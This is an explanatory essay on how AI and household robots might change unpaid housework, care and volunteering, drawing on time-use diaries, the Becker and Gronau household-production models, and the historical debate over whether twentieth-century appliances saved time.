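# How AI and robots may change unpaid housework, care and volunteering

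## What is unpaid work, and how much of it do people do?

Unpaid work is the housework, care and volunteering that people could, in principle, pay someone else to do. It includes cooking, cleaning, shopping, bringing up children, looking after ageing relatives and helping at a food bank. Official employment statistics mostly leave it out. In *Household Production and the Household Economy*, the economist Duncan Ironmonger points out that a person who spends the whole week on household duties counts as "not economically active". In surveys he cites from 12 rich countries between 1985 and 1992, adults averaged 26 hours of unpaid work a week and 24 hours of paid work.

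Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change work deal mostly with paid jobs. But a robot that folds laundry or a chatbot that plans the week's meals would change the unpaid half of people's working time. How much that half could change depends on what people do in those hours.

### The third-person test

Most statisticians separate unpaid work from leisure with a rule that the economist Margaret Reid published in 1934. As Ironmonger quotes it, an activity is productive if it "might be delegated to a paid worker". Later writers call this the third-person test, and usually also count activities that a bought good could replace. Cooking dinner passes the test because the household could hire a cook or order a takeaway. Eating the dinner, watching a film and playing tennis fail because someone who paid another person to do them would get none of the benefit.

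An activity can count as unpaid work even if the person doing it enjoys it, as many people enjoy playing with their children, gardening or walking the dog. Miranda (2011), in *Cooking, Caring and Volunteering*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), argues that this enjoyment can't be passed on to anyone else, and that plenty of people enjoy their paid jobs too. A parent could pay a childminder to play with the child, so play is unpaid work. The OECD also counts cooking for pleasure, whether the cook is alone or giving a dinner party. Japan's statistics bureau has listed gardening and making sweets "as hobbies" separately and classed them as leisure. Miranda counted them as unpaid work to compare Japan with other countries.

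Study fails the test, however useful it is, because a person can't learn the piano by paying someone else to take the lessons. Travel also fails, strictly speaking, but statisticians usually classify a journey by its purpose, so the school run counts as childcare. Ironmonger would widen the test to include anything a household could get by renting equipment as well as by hiring a worker. That version suits a world in which a family might rent a robot instead of paying a cleaner.

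Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, makes the more basic objection that the test judges non-market activity by a market standard and so helps to marginalize it. The objection has some merit, since under Reid's rule comforting a baby at night counts as work only because nannies exist. The market standard is less of a drawback for questions about automation, because the test already depends on whether someone outside the family could do the task, though not on whether the family would want that.

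Reid's idea also influenced the national accounts, the rules countries use to calculate gross domestic product (GDP). In *A critique of approaches to 'domestic work'*, the historian Jane Whittle traces the definition of production that the United Nations adopted in 1993 to Reid. Under that definition, washing, preparing meals and caring for children are all productive. The United Nations still excluded unpaid household services from GDP, a decision it described as a compromise. Whittle also mentions an older complaint by the economist A. C. Pigou that national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper.

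Economists also use the term home production for making goods and services at home from time, machines and purchases. A family meal takes groceries, electricity, a cooker and part of somebody's evening. Volunteering is unpaid work but falls outside home production, because other people receive the benefit. The term is useful here because it covers machines as one input among several. It also helps show that technology can add to unpaid work. Ironmonger gives the examples of supermarkets, cash machines and self-service petrol pumps, which replaced paid staff time with customers' unpaid time.

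### How a time diary works

People are poor at estimating how many hours a week they spend on tasks such as laundry, so statisticians prefer time diaries, in which people list everything they did in a single day and how long each activity took. The American Time Use Survey, which the US Census Bureau has run since 2003 for the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, is among the most detailed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) gives the latest results, which cover 2025 and are based on interviews with about 6,100 people.

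The Census Bureau draws its sample from households that have just finished their last interview for the monthly labour-force survey. It picks one person aged 15 or over at random from each household and assigns that person a day of the week. The day after the assigned day, an interviewer telephones and asks what the person did, in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., including how long each activity took, where it happened and who else was there. Half of the sample reports on a Saturday or Sunday to provide enough weekend diaries, and the statisticians then weight the answers so that weekends count for their normal share of the week. If someone was doing two things at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one. If the person cannot say, the interviewer records the first one mentioned.

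Coders then assign each main activity to a category, and their rules greatly affect how unpaid work is measured. Making breakfast for a son is a household activity. Watching television with a child is leisure, but keeping an eye on a child in the swimming pool is childcare. Helping a spouse cook counts as food preparation, because the whole household eats the dinner, whereas filling in the spouse's insurance form counts as helping an adult.

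A single day's diary is a poor guide to one person's habits, because somebody who cleans every Saturday but reports on a Tuesday will show no cleaning. Over thousands of diaries this evens out. The Bureau publishes two averages, one across everybody and one across only those who did the activity on their diary day, and the two can differ widely. In 2025, volunteering averaged 0.12 hours a day across the population but 2.18 hours among the people who volunteered that day.

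### The American figures for 2025

The table gives average hours per day for everyone aged 15 and over, including people with no children and people who did none of the activity. The rows for cleaning, laundry and planning come from a companion table, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities*.

| Main activity, hours per day, 2025 | All | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
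| Household activities, total | 1.99 | 1.58 | 2.38 |
| – food preparation and cleanup | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| – interior cleaning | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| – laundry | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| – lawn and garden care | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| – organisation and planning | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Purchasing goods and services | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Care of household members | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Care of people in other households | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
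| Volunteering | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The five main categories add up to about 3.4 hours of unpaid work a day, or 24 hours a week. Women average 4.0 hours a day and men 2.8. These totals are rough because purchasing includes haircuts and medical appointments, which people can't have someone else attend for them. The same population, which includes students and retired people, averaged 3.3 hours a day of paid work, including commuting and job-hunting.

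Childcare is concentrated in a few years of life, which an average over everybody does not show. Primary childcare means care as the main activity, such as bathing a child or reading aloud. Among adults living with a child under 6, women spent 2.8 hours a day on it and men 1.7. For men and women together, physical care took the most time, at nearly an hour a day, and play took a little over half an hour. In households where the youngest child was 6 or older, adults spent an average of 47 minutes a day on primary childcare.

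Secondary childcare means having a child in one's charge while doing something else, and people do far more of it than primary childcare. Adults living with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day (5.7 for women and 4.3 for men). They spent most of that time on leisure (1.9 hours) and household activities (1.2 hours). At weekends the average rose to 7.6 hours.

The most recent figures on care of older people are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025), which pools the diaries from 2023 and 2024. About 38.2 million people, 14 per cent of those aged 15 and over, were looking after someone aged 65 or over, usually a relative, who needed help because of a condition related to ageing. On a given day, 28 per cent of these carers provided care, for an average of 3.9 hours. Counting days when they gave no care, people who cared only for someone in their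 own household averaged 3.2 hours a day, compared with 32 minutes for those caring for someone who lived elsewhere.

These hours hardly show in the table above. Direct care of adults as a main activity averaged under three minutes a day across the population in 2025. But interviewers also ask carers to identify every activity during which they were giving care, and the Bureau counts companionship and "being available to assist" as care. On caring days, about a third of the time went on activities classed as leisure in the ordinary diary.

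Volunteering takes little time by comparison, about seven minutes a day on average, and 5.3 per cent of people do any on a given day. The category covers only work for or through an organisation. Driving a neighbour to hospital as a favour counts as care of people in other households, so a broader definition of volunteering, as help to the community in general, would include both rows.

The 2025 data include no diaries for the 43 days from 30 September to 11 November because a federal government shutdown stopped all interviewing. The Bureau weighted the diaries from 12 November to 30 December to represent the missing days as well. It says that time use has shown little seasonal variation in the past, but that it cannot measure the effect of the loss. Gardening was probably underestimated, because its fourth-quarter average of 0.06 hours a day, against 0.24 in the third quarter, rests almost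 entirely on late November and December. Cooking may be overestimated, since Thanksgiving and Christmas carry extra weight. Neither error would change the annual total for household activities by more than a few minutes.

### Other countries

The gap between women and men is wider in most of the world than in the United States. UN Women's *The Gender Snapshot 2025* (2025) reports that women and girls worldwide spend 2.5 times as many hours a day on unpaid domestic and care work as men do, and more than four times as many in Northern Africa and Western Asia. The American ratio for household activities is about 1.5. The total amount of unpaid work also varies between countries. Miranda found an average of 3.4 hours a day across 29 countries, with Mexico at 4.2 and Japan, Korea and China at 2.7 or less, but the diaries date from 1998 to 2009 and are too old to serve as current estimates.

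Comparisons of childcare need more caution. Observador's *Mulheres gastam mais do dobro do tempo no cuidado de crianças* (2026) reports from the European Union's Gender Equality Index that 41 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men spend more than 35 hours a week on childcare. Thirty-five hours a week is five hours a day, well above the 2.8 hours of primary care that American women with a child under 6 record in their diaries. It is closer to the American figure for secondary care, so the European respondents were probably counting much of the time when they were responsible for children but not actively caring for them.

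### What diaries leave out

American interviewers don't collect background activities other than childcare and eldercare. If someone cooks while the washing machine runs and they talk to a relative on the phone, the interviewers record only the cooking. Some countries do ask about secondary activities, but Miranda notes that people track their main activity carefully and tend to overlook the rest, so the wording of the form matters a lot. Australia's diary gave clear examples of minding a child in the background, and parents of children under 15 reported almost four hours a day of it, far more than parents elsewhere.

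Being on call is even harder to record, because an on-call parent may be doing nothing in particular. Miranda writes that passive childcare "merely constrains other activities". Statisticians try to measure it by asking either who was nearby or whether a child was in the respondent's care. In the older American data, parents reported having a child in their care for 6.7 hours a day, compared with well under two hours of primary childcare.

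Unpaid work also includes the mental load, the anticipating, planning, deciding and checking that keep a household running. An example is noticing that the school shoes no longer fit and remembering, a week later, to ask whether anyone bought new ones. The nearest category in the Bureau of Labor Statistics tables is household and personal organisation and planning, which took women 11 minutes a day in 2025 and men 5. Those minutes include only planning that people named as their main activity, so a father who works out the week's meals while driving to the office is counted as commuting. The true amount is surely larger, but we cannot tell from these data how much larger, or whether women do the same share of the unrecorded planning as of the recorded planning. This is a serious gap for any estimate of what AI software could do at home, since a chatbot can plan and remind without a body.

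### On-call time and machines

Estimates of the time a household robot could save usually start with the hours people spend on chores. This overstates the free time that parents of young children would gain, because they are often looking after a child while they do chores. The American tables allow a rough estimate of this overlap. In 2025, women living with a child under 6 spent 2.33 hours a day on household activities, and had a child in their care for 1.64 of those hours, or about 70 per cent. Men in such households spent 1.46 hours, and had a child in their care for 0.76 of them, or about half.

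If a machine took over all of those chores, the woman in this average household would get back 2.3 hours, but for 1.6 of them she would still have to stay within reach of a child. She could rest, play with the child or do some paid work from home, and any of these may be worth a lot to her. She could not work a shift in a shop or go to an evening class unless someone else looked after the child, which a babysitter could do without taking on any of the chores.

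The calculation exaggerates the tie in some homes. When two parents are home, both may report that the child is in their care, although either could leave. Miranda raises this objection to questions about responsibility. In other homes, the calculation understates the tie. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts secondary childcare only from the time the first child wakes until the last one goes to bed, and only while the adult is awake. A lone parent watching television after the children have gone to bed is therefore counted only as being at leisure. The bureau also leaves carers' sleep out of its eldercare estimates, so it doesn't count the hours when a daughter sleeps lightly in case her father falls.

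## What does economics predict when housework gets cheaper or paid work shrinks?

The estimate of how much time a chore-doing machine would save parents assumed that the family wants the same amount of cooking, cleaning and laundry as before, which economists don't usually assume. If a load of washing takes less time, people may wash more often. If a job pays less or disappears, they may start cooking meals they used to buy. Two models, from 1965 and 1977, help predict whether hours of housework go up or down.

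### The household as a small factory

The economist Gary Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treated the household as a "small factory". What people want, in this account, is a dinner or a clean shirt, and they make it from purchases and time:

Z = f(x, T)

Z is the amount of the thing made, x the goods that go into it, T the hours, and f the household's method of combining them. For most of the paper Becker assumes that each unit of Z takes a fixed quantity of goods, b, and a fixed number of hours, t. If goods cost p each and an hour is worth w, the wage the person could have earned instead, the full cost π of one unit is

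π = pb + wt

Including the value of the cook's time, a home-cooked dinner that takes $8 of groceries and an hour from someone who could earn $20 an hour costs $28. A $22 takeaway that takes the same person fifteen minutes to fetch costs $27. If the cook's wage rises to $30, the difference grows from $1 to $8.50, so the household has more reason to buy takeaway. At these full prices, the household's total consumption cannot exceed its "full income", which is what its members could earn by working every available hour, plus any other income.

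Becker also asked what happens when time at home becomes more productive, giving supermarkets, cars, telephones and electric razors as examples. Things that take a lot of time become easier to produce relative to other things, so people want more of them, which draws hours away from paid work. But the household is also better off and wants more of most things, including things that cost money, and somebody has to do more paid work to buy them. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger, so an hour saved on housework doesn't necessarily become an hour of paid work.

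### Separating housework from leisure

Becker thought economists could do without a concept of leisure. Reuben Gronau reintroduced it in *Leisure, Home Production, and Work* (1977) and distinguished it from housework using a rule similar to Reid's third-person test.

In Gronau's model a person divides the day between paid work, home work (H hours) and leisure. Consumption, X, is the sum of what the person buys, G, and what the person makes at home:

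X = G + f(H)

Here f(H) is home output. It grows more slowly with each extra hour, because people do the most useful jobs first. A bought meal and an equally good home-cooked one count as the same thing. With the price of bought goods set at 1, someone who also has a paid job keeps working at home until the last hour there produces goods worth exactly an hour's wage:

f′(H) = w

where f′(H) is the output of that last hour. Suppose the first hour of housework in a day saves $30 that the household would otherwise have spent, the second $20 and the third $12. Someone who earns $18 an hour stops after two hours. At a wage of $25 the same person stops after one, and at $10 carries on for all three. A windfall that leaves the wage alone, such as an inheritance, doesn't change home work at all as long as the person keeps a paid job. It goes into more goods and more leisure.

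AI can enter this model in two places. Let A multiply the output of every hour of home work, as a better tool would, and let p now stand for the price of the bought substitute. The condition becomes

A f′(H) = w/p

If a tool doubles what each hour produces, the three hours are worth $60, $40 and $24, and the person earning $18 an hour does three hours of housework instead of two. If a robot cleaning service halves the price of buying the same work, the hours are worth $15, $10 and $6, and the person does none. In this model, better tools therefore increase home work and cheaper replacements reduce it. The first prediction looks odd. It depends on home and bought goods being perfect substitutes, so that the household can always replace more purchases with its own work, but most housework has no perfect substitute.

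### When an hour of housework produces more

A more general version uses the demand elasticity, η (eta), the percentage by which the amount wanted rises when its cost falls by one per cent. Suppose that time is the only input. If h is hours and A is output per hour, then

Z = Ah

One unit of output takes 1/A hours and so costs w/A. With a constant demand elasticity, the household wants

Z = k(w/A)^(−η)

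where k is a constant for how much the household would want at a cost of 1. Dividing both sides by A gives the hours:

h = k w^(−η) A^(η − 1)

If A starts at 1 and the value of time does not change, the change in the logarithm of hours is

Δ ln h = (η − 1) ln A

The −1 in the bracket is the time saved on the old amount of output, and the η is the time spent on extra output. The table shows the result for a doubling of output per hour. The last column applies it to the 43 minutes a day that Americans spent on food preparation and cleanup in 2025.

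| Demand elasticity η | Change in hours when A = 2 | Cooking and cleanup, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50% | 21 |
| 0.5 | −29% | 30 |
| 1 | no change | 43 |
| 1.5 | +41% | 60 |

People gain in all four rows. At η = 1 they spend as long in the kitchen as before, so a time diary would show no effect, but they get twice as much out of that time, perhaps as better or more varied meals.

The elasticity for a chore depends partly on how much of it the household currently pays others to do, because households can replace those purchases with their own work when doing the chore at home takes less time or money. Becker gives the example of shaves, which were still an important part of American barbers' sales in the 1920s but had almost disappeared by the 1950s, because safety and electric razors let men shave at home. Customers no longer had to travel to the barber and wait, but they had to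 do the shaving themselves.

A rough formula for this is

η = θe + (1 − θ)ε

θ (theta) is the share of home-cooked meals in the full cost of all the household's meals, e is the demand elasticity for meals of any kind, and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution between home-cooked and bought ones. Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis (2011), in *Time Use During Recessions*, found that a value of about 2.5 for home and market goods in general made a standard macroeconomic model fit American time diaries. With that value, and with θ = 0.7 and e = 0.5 as illustrative guesses, η comes to 1.1, so a small improvement in kitchen productivity would slightly increase cooking time. A large improvement works differently, because the household runs out of takeaways to replace. With the same figures, and allowing θ to rise along the way, a doubling of A cuts cooking time by about 6 per cent. Without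 any takeaways to replace, the cut would be 29 per cent.

The derivation also holds the value of time fixed. But people whose employers set their hours can't use the time saved at home for more paid work, so an hour becomes worth less to them and the cost of time-consuming chores falls further.

### When machines get cheaper

Many machines do part of a job and leave the rest to a person. Suppose the household produces Z from h hours of its own time, each worth w, and m units of machine services, each costing r, and that doubling both inputs doubles the output. A unit of machine services might be one run of a dishwasher or an hour of a robot's work. Let s be the machine's share of the full cost, and let σ (sigma) be the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which m/h rises when r/w falls by one per cent.

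Now let r change by a small amount, d ln r in logarithms, while w stays the same.

1. The cost of a unit of output changes by s d ln r, because the machine accounts for only the fraction s of it.
2. The amount the household wants changes by −ηs d ln r.
3. The household also changes its method. By the definition of σ, d ln m − d ln h = −σ d ln r. For a given output, extra machine services have to make up for the lost hours, so (1 − s) d ln h + s d ln m = 0. Putting the two together gives d ln h = sσ d ln r.

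Adding the changes in steps 2 and 3 gives the total change in hours:

d ln h = s(σ − η) d ln r

When the machine gets cheaper, d ln r is negative, so hours fall only if σ exceeds η, meaning that the household shifts work to the machine more readily than it increases the output it wants. Time spent on laundry could rise or fall. If a machine washes cheaply but somebody still has to sort, load, hang and fold, σ is low, and a household that responds by washing twice as often will spend longer on laundry.

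If s = 0.2, σ = 1.5 and η = 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the price of machine services reduces hours by about 2 per cent. If σ = 0.5 and η = 1 instead, the same price cut increases hours by about 1 per cent. Both effects are small because the machine accounts for only a fifth of the cost.

The formula is an approximation that is accurate only for small price changes, because the machine's cost share, s, changes with the price. In the first case, the formula predicts that halving the price of machine services cuts hours by 13 per cent. An exact calculation with constant elasticities gives 15 per cent, because the cost share rises to 26 per cent. For a 90 per cent fall in price, the formula gives a 37 per cent cut and the exact calculation gives 51 per cent.

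The approximation is least useful for a machine that hardly anyone owns. A household without a robot has s = 0, so the formula predicts no response to a price cut. That is correct for a family that would buy a robot at $5,000 and sees the price drop from $20,000 to $18,000, but the formula can't predict the purchase at $5,000. The values of σ are also uncertain. When Becker wrote, the only empirical estimate of substitution between time and goods was for recreation, and it was below 1.

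### When paid work shrinks

AI used outside the home could also change unpaid work, by lowering wages or reducing the paid hours available. In Gronau's model, a lower wage makes more household tasks worth doing oneself. Someone who loses paid hours and can't find others has time that is worth less than the old wage, and spends more of it on both unpaid work at home and leisure. The model doesn't determine how much goes to each.

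The recession that began at the end of 2007 offers some evidence. Aguiar and colleagues analysed 76,203 American Time Use Survey diaries from 2003 to 2010, covering people aged 18 to 65. Average paid work fell from 32.9 hours a week in 2007 to 30.1 in 2010. Americans had been cutting back on housework and taking more leisure for years before the recession, so a simple before-and-after comparison mixes that trend with the effect of losing work. That comparison suggests that nearly 80 per cent of the lost time went to leisure and almost none to home production.

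To remove trends common to all states, Aguiar, Hurst and Karabarbounis compared changes across states. They grouped the time-use diaries into four two-year periods, calculated how each state's average hours changed from one period to the next, and measured how much more home production, childcare and leisure rose in states where paid work fell further. For every ten hours of paid work lost, about three went to home production, including 1.3 to core chores such as cooking and cleaning, 0.8 to shopping, 0.7 to home maintenance and repairs, and 0.4 to the care of other adults. Childcare took another 0.6 hours. Leisure took about five, more than two of them sleep, and education, health care and civic activities together took 1.2. The published version, *Time Use during the Great Recession* (2013), gives the same 30 per cent for home production and 50 per cent for leisure.

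Leisure gets the larger share partly because people start with much more of it, when sleep and meals are counted. Relative to its starting level, home production responded three to four times as strongly as leisure. The macroeconomic model the researchers tested, which adds home production to a standard account of the business cycle, had predicted an even larger shift. Its original version assumed an elasticity of 5 between home and market goods, and they had to lower it to about 2.5.

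They call their shares "accounting devices", since people may choose paid and unpaid hours together. The shares also cover whole states, where some people lost jobs, others lost overtime and most lost neither. Other studies they cite found quite different shares. Burda and Hamermesh found that people in areas with temporarily high unemployment put around 75 per cent of the lost hours into home production. Lee, Kawaguchi and Hamermesh studied Japan and Korea, where laws cut working hours, and found that very little of the freed time went into home production.

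The share of lost work hours that goes to housework probably depends a lot on why the hours were lost. A laid-off worker has less money as well as more time, and cooking at home saves money. If AI led employers to shorten the working week without cutting pay, people would have less reason to do for themselves what they would otherwise buy, so I would expect a smaller share to go to housework than in the recession.

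### What AI at work has done to hours so far

So far there is little sign that AI at work is sending people home earlier. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used American time diaries from 2022 and 2023, on either side of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, to test whether working hours changed more in occupations whose tasks a chatbot could help with. Being in an occupation three-quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than a quarter of the way up, was associated with 3.75 more hours of paid work a week and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure. In a longer comparison, from 2004 to 2023, they measured exposure by matching AI patents to job descriptions and found a difference of 2.25 hours of work, or 1.15 after allowing for fixed differences between occupations.

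The extra work came mostly out of leisure away from screens, such as relaxing and socialising. Most other uses of time, including home production and childcare, showed no significant link with AI exposure. Jiang and colleagues suggest three reasons for the longer hours: AI makes an hour of work more productive and so more worth doing, it helps employers monitor staff, and workers with little bargaining power can't turn the gains into time off. In support of the monitoring explanation, they found that when people began working from home during the pandemic, hours rose more in occupations with greater exposure to AI monitoring.

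The 3.75-hour figure is doubtful. It is more than a tenth of the sample's average working week, in a year when many workers had barely tried a chatbot. The study also measures an occupation's exposure to the technology, not whether workers used it. Desk jobs were also changing for other reasons between 2022 and 2023, including the continuing adjustment after the pandemic. The smaller estimate of 1.15 hours is more plausible, though it is also a correlation.

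Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8 per cent on average, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of these users reported little or no change. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving averaged 1.4 per cent. Workers who saved more time didn't report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Instead, the share of work time that users spent on breaks and other slack rose by 1.3 percentage points.

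The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Suh and Oh asked about active working time, excluding breaks and idle time, but someone filling in a diary may well count a slow afternoon at the office as work. So a person could spend longer at work and do less while there. That would give the household no extra hours for cooking or childcare, except perhaps when the employee works from home and can do laundry. Both studies describe early tools, and the Korean results rest on workers' own estimates of time saved.

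### Models of advanced AI that include the home

Most economic models of advanced AI concern firms. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises growth models by Korinek and Suh, Restrepo, Jones and others. The summary covers production, tasks, wages and risk, but not hours of unpaid work. Bharat Chandar points out in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that people decide whether to work by comparing a job with what else they could do with the time, so AI's effect on those alternatives matters as well as its effect on jobs.

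A few recent models include the home. In *Automation and the fall and rise of the servant economy*, Krenz and Strulik (2025) model households that can do tasks themselves, use machines or hire servants, while automation advances in both homes and firms. They calibrate the model to the United States from 1900 to 2020, and attribute the decline of servants before 1960 to household automation. The model includes high-skilled and low-skilled households. If AI and other automation in firms widened the pay gap between them, well-paid households would find it cheaper to hire a person, and might do so before buying a robot.

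In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) apply a time-allocation model to web browsing at home and find that people who adopt ChatGPT spend more time on online leisure. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, associate AI at work with a loss of leisure. However, the browsing records don't cover cooking, cleaning or physical care.

Gronau's condition can show why a model needs to include both housework and paid work. People do less housework when w/(pA) rises, where w is their wage, p is the price of bought housework and A is their productivity at home. Suppose that AI cuts a person's wage by 20 per cent, halves the price of bought housework and makes the person's own housework 50 per cent more productive. The ratio rises by about 7 per cent, so the person does slightly less at home. If the price of bought housework falls by only a quarter, the ratio drops by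 29 per cent and the person does more. A forecast based only on what robots can do would miss this difference, because the robots' abilities could be the same in both cases.

### What the models leave out

Gronau's model has one decision-maker, and most homes with couples have two. Becker gave the division of labour within families a single paragraph, in which members who are relatively better at earning do less at home. If AI raised one partner's earning power, the other would take on more of the housework, as though the two had agreed on a common goal. Later "collective" models give each partner separate preferences. In a simple version the household maximises

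μU₁ + (1 − μ)U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the two partners' satisfaction and μ (mu), between 0 and 1, is the weight of the first partner's wishes. Chiappori and Lewbel (2015), in *Gary Becker's A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, show how Becker's framework extends to models of this family. A fall in one partner's wage can then have two effects, making that person's time cheaper and also weakening that person's say. Bargaining could also decide whether a couple buys a robot at all, since the partner who would save the time may not be the one who controls the money.

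Standard collective models assume that couples reach an efficient arrangement, in which neither partner could gain without the other losing. They predict that when one partner's wage rises relative to the other's, that partner moves time from housework to paid work. Claudio Costanzo's *Industrial Automation and Intra Household Labor Supply* tests this prediction with American time diaries and reports a pattern that challenges it.

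Norms are one possible reason for such a failure. Becker's and Gronau's models can explain why American women spend nearly four times as long on laundry as men only if women earn less or are better at it. Norms also affect how clean people expect a house to be before guests arrive. The models treat that standard as a fixed taste, but if everyone's floors become cleaner, people may start to expect more, which would raise demand for cleaning even if its price stayed the same.

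The models also count each hour once. In a footnote, Becker assumes that when the same time serves several purposes, the household can divide the cost neatly among them, but this assumption fits secondary childcare poorly.

Care is the hardest case, because its value can depend on who gives it. Gronau's model treats an hour from a childminder and an hour from a parent as interchangeable if the quality is the same. Aguiar and colleagues kept childcare separate from other home production, noting that people with higher incomes spend less time on housework but more on their children, and that parents rank playing with their children among their most enjoyable activities. But parents also pay large sums for childcare, so some hours of parental care do have substitutes.

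One way to handle this is to let people value the activity itself as well as its results. Suh and Oh do so for paid jobs, with a fulfilment term

M = Σ ωᵢℓᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the time a worker spends on task i and ωᵢ (omega) is how meaningful the worker finds it. The same term could go into a model of the home, with a low ω for scrubbing the oven and a high one for reading to a child. A household would then hand over the oven as soon as a machine could do it cheaply, and might keep the reading however cheap the alternative became. The term covers only the feelings of the person doing the task, however. A child or an elderly father may also care who is in the room, and a full model would need to count that too.

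## Did earlier household machines save time?

In the models above, a cheaper machine can either reduce or increase the hours a household spends on chores. The history of housework should show which happened in the twentieth century, when running water, electricity, washing machines and vacuum cleaners reached most homes in rich countries. Researchers have argued about that history for fifty years. They mostly accept that machines made individual tasks quicker, but disagree about whether people ended up with less to do.

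Machines could save a lot of time on a single task. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) describes a test that the US Rural Electrification Administration ran with 12 farm wives in 1945 and 1946. Mrs Verett, who already had a petrol-driven washing machine before the test, took about 4 hours to wash a 38-pound load of laundry without electricity and another 4.5 hours to iron it. With an electric washer, dryer and iron and a new water heater, she washed it in 41 minutes and ironed it in an hour and three-quarters, saving 71 per cent of the time in total. In 1900, 98 per cent of American households used a scrubboard, and most had to carry their water in.

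### The case that appliances freed women for paid work

About 5 per cent of married American women had paid jobs in 1900 and about 50 per cent in 1980. Greenwood and colleagues asked how much of that rise cheaper appliances could explain, using a model built on Becker's theory of the household. Each household has a man who always works full time and a woman who does all the housework and may also take a job. Its satisfaction in any period is

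μ ln m + ν ln n + (1 − μ − ν) ln l

where m is bought goods, n is home-made goods and l is the couple's combined leisure. (The μ here is a weight on bought goods, unrelated to the bargaining weight in the previous section.) The logarithms mean that each further hour of lost leisure hurts more than the one before.

In the model, housework takes 58 hours a week without appliances and 18 with them, and households can't choose hours in between. Appliances also raise the output of housework eightfold, a figure based on the rise in the value of appliances per person between 1925 and 1980. Households decide when to buy appliances, knowing that the price falls by 8.3 per cent a year, so rich households buy first and poor ones wait. Women earn 48 per cent of men's pay in 1900 and 59 per cent in 1980. The researchers set the weights households give to bought goods (0.33) and home-made ones (0.20) so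 that the model matched women's employment and spending on appliances in 1980.

A simplified calculation, leaving out saving and the price of the appliances, shows how this works. A couple has 224 waking hours a week. If the man works 40 hours and housework takes 58, they have 126 hours of leisure, and a full-time job for the woman cuts that to 86. If appliances reduce housework to 18 hours, the same job cuts leisure from 166 hours to 126, which is a smaller proportional loss. In the table, the gain from her earnings is 0.33 × ln(1 + φ), where φ is her pay as a fraction of his, and the loss is 0.47 × ln(leisure without her job ÷ leisure with it). The last column gives the long-run result of the full model, in which women can work for only part of their lives.

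| Housework, hours a week | Women's pay relative to men's | Gain from her earnings | Loss of leisure | Married women in paid work, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 48% | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0% |
| 58 | 59% | 0.153 | 0.180 | 10% |
| 18 | 48% | 0.129 | 0.130 | 28% |
| 18 | 59% | 0.153 | 0.130 | 51% |

Appliances alone therefore account for 28 of the 51 percentage points, the figure Greenwood and colleagues emphasise, and higher relative pay alone accounts for 10. The other 13 points appear only when the two changes happen together, because better pay attracts few women who still have 58 hours of housework to do. Crediting all 13 to appliances would raise their contribution to 41 points. In a second version of the model, women can divide their time freely and machines can partly replace it. Appliances and other time-saving goods then explain about half of the rise. In this version, cheaper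 machines reduce housework only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. This is the condition from the previous section, that the elasticity of substitution must exceed the elasticity of demand, with the demand elasticity set at 1.

The model assumes that appliances saved time, so it can't be used as evidence that they did. The fall from 58 hours to 18 comes from estimates by the economic historian Stanley Lebergott, which cover only meals, laundry and cleaning and which other researchers have disputed. In the model, new technology causes the entire fall. If the true fall was much smaller, appliances also had a much smaller effect on employment.

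### Evidence from appliance prices

In *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008) compared women's employment with the price of appliances relative to other consumer prices. According to *The future of unpaid work* (Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues, 2023), the study used data from 17 OECD countries and found that cheaper appliances went with a substantial and statistically significant rise in women's participation in the labour force. Prices make a better test than ownership because a family with two incomes can more easily afford a dishwasher, so the woman's job may lead to the purchase rather than the other way round. One family's purchase has no noticeable effect on a national price index.

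*Trade in Appliances, Household Production, and Labor Force Participation* (Medina, Sotelo and Velasquez, 2025) found that labour force participation in Peru rose as imported appliances got cheaper. The study combined four censuses with household surveys and customs records from 1981 to 2017.

But other things changed in the same decades. An article on the research website Ideas for India sets out the rival view that new social norms and new kinds of jobs drew American women into paid work. Greenwood and colleagues accept that both may have mattered, and doubt that anyone will ever measure each cause precisely. When appliance prices fall while attitudes are changing, a study that cannot separate the two will overstate the effect of prices.

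Employment is also an indirect measure of time saved. A woman who takes a job may do less housework because she has less time for it, whatever machines she owns. Or she may do as much housework as before and give up leisure instead.

### Housewives' hours

Joann Vanek started the dispute over whether household machines saved time with a 1974 article in *Scientific American*. As the sociologist Allison Daminger recounts in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, Vanek compared American time diaries from the previous fifty years. Women with paid jobs did less housework than earlier generations, but full-time housewives did as much as ever, although advertisements had promised that machines would spare them the work.

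The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household machines had not reduced the time housewives spent working. *Less Work For Mother?*, a shorter version of the argument in Invention & Technology, reports that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week in the early time studies and the same half a century later. In the early studies, only the number of small children made much difference to the total.

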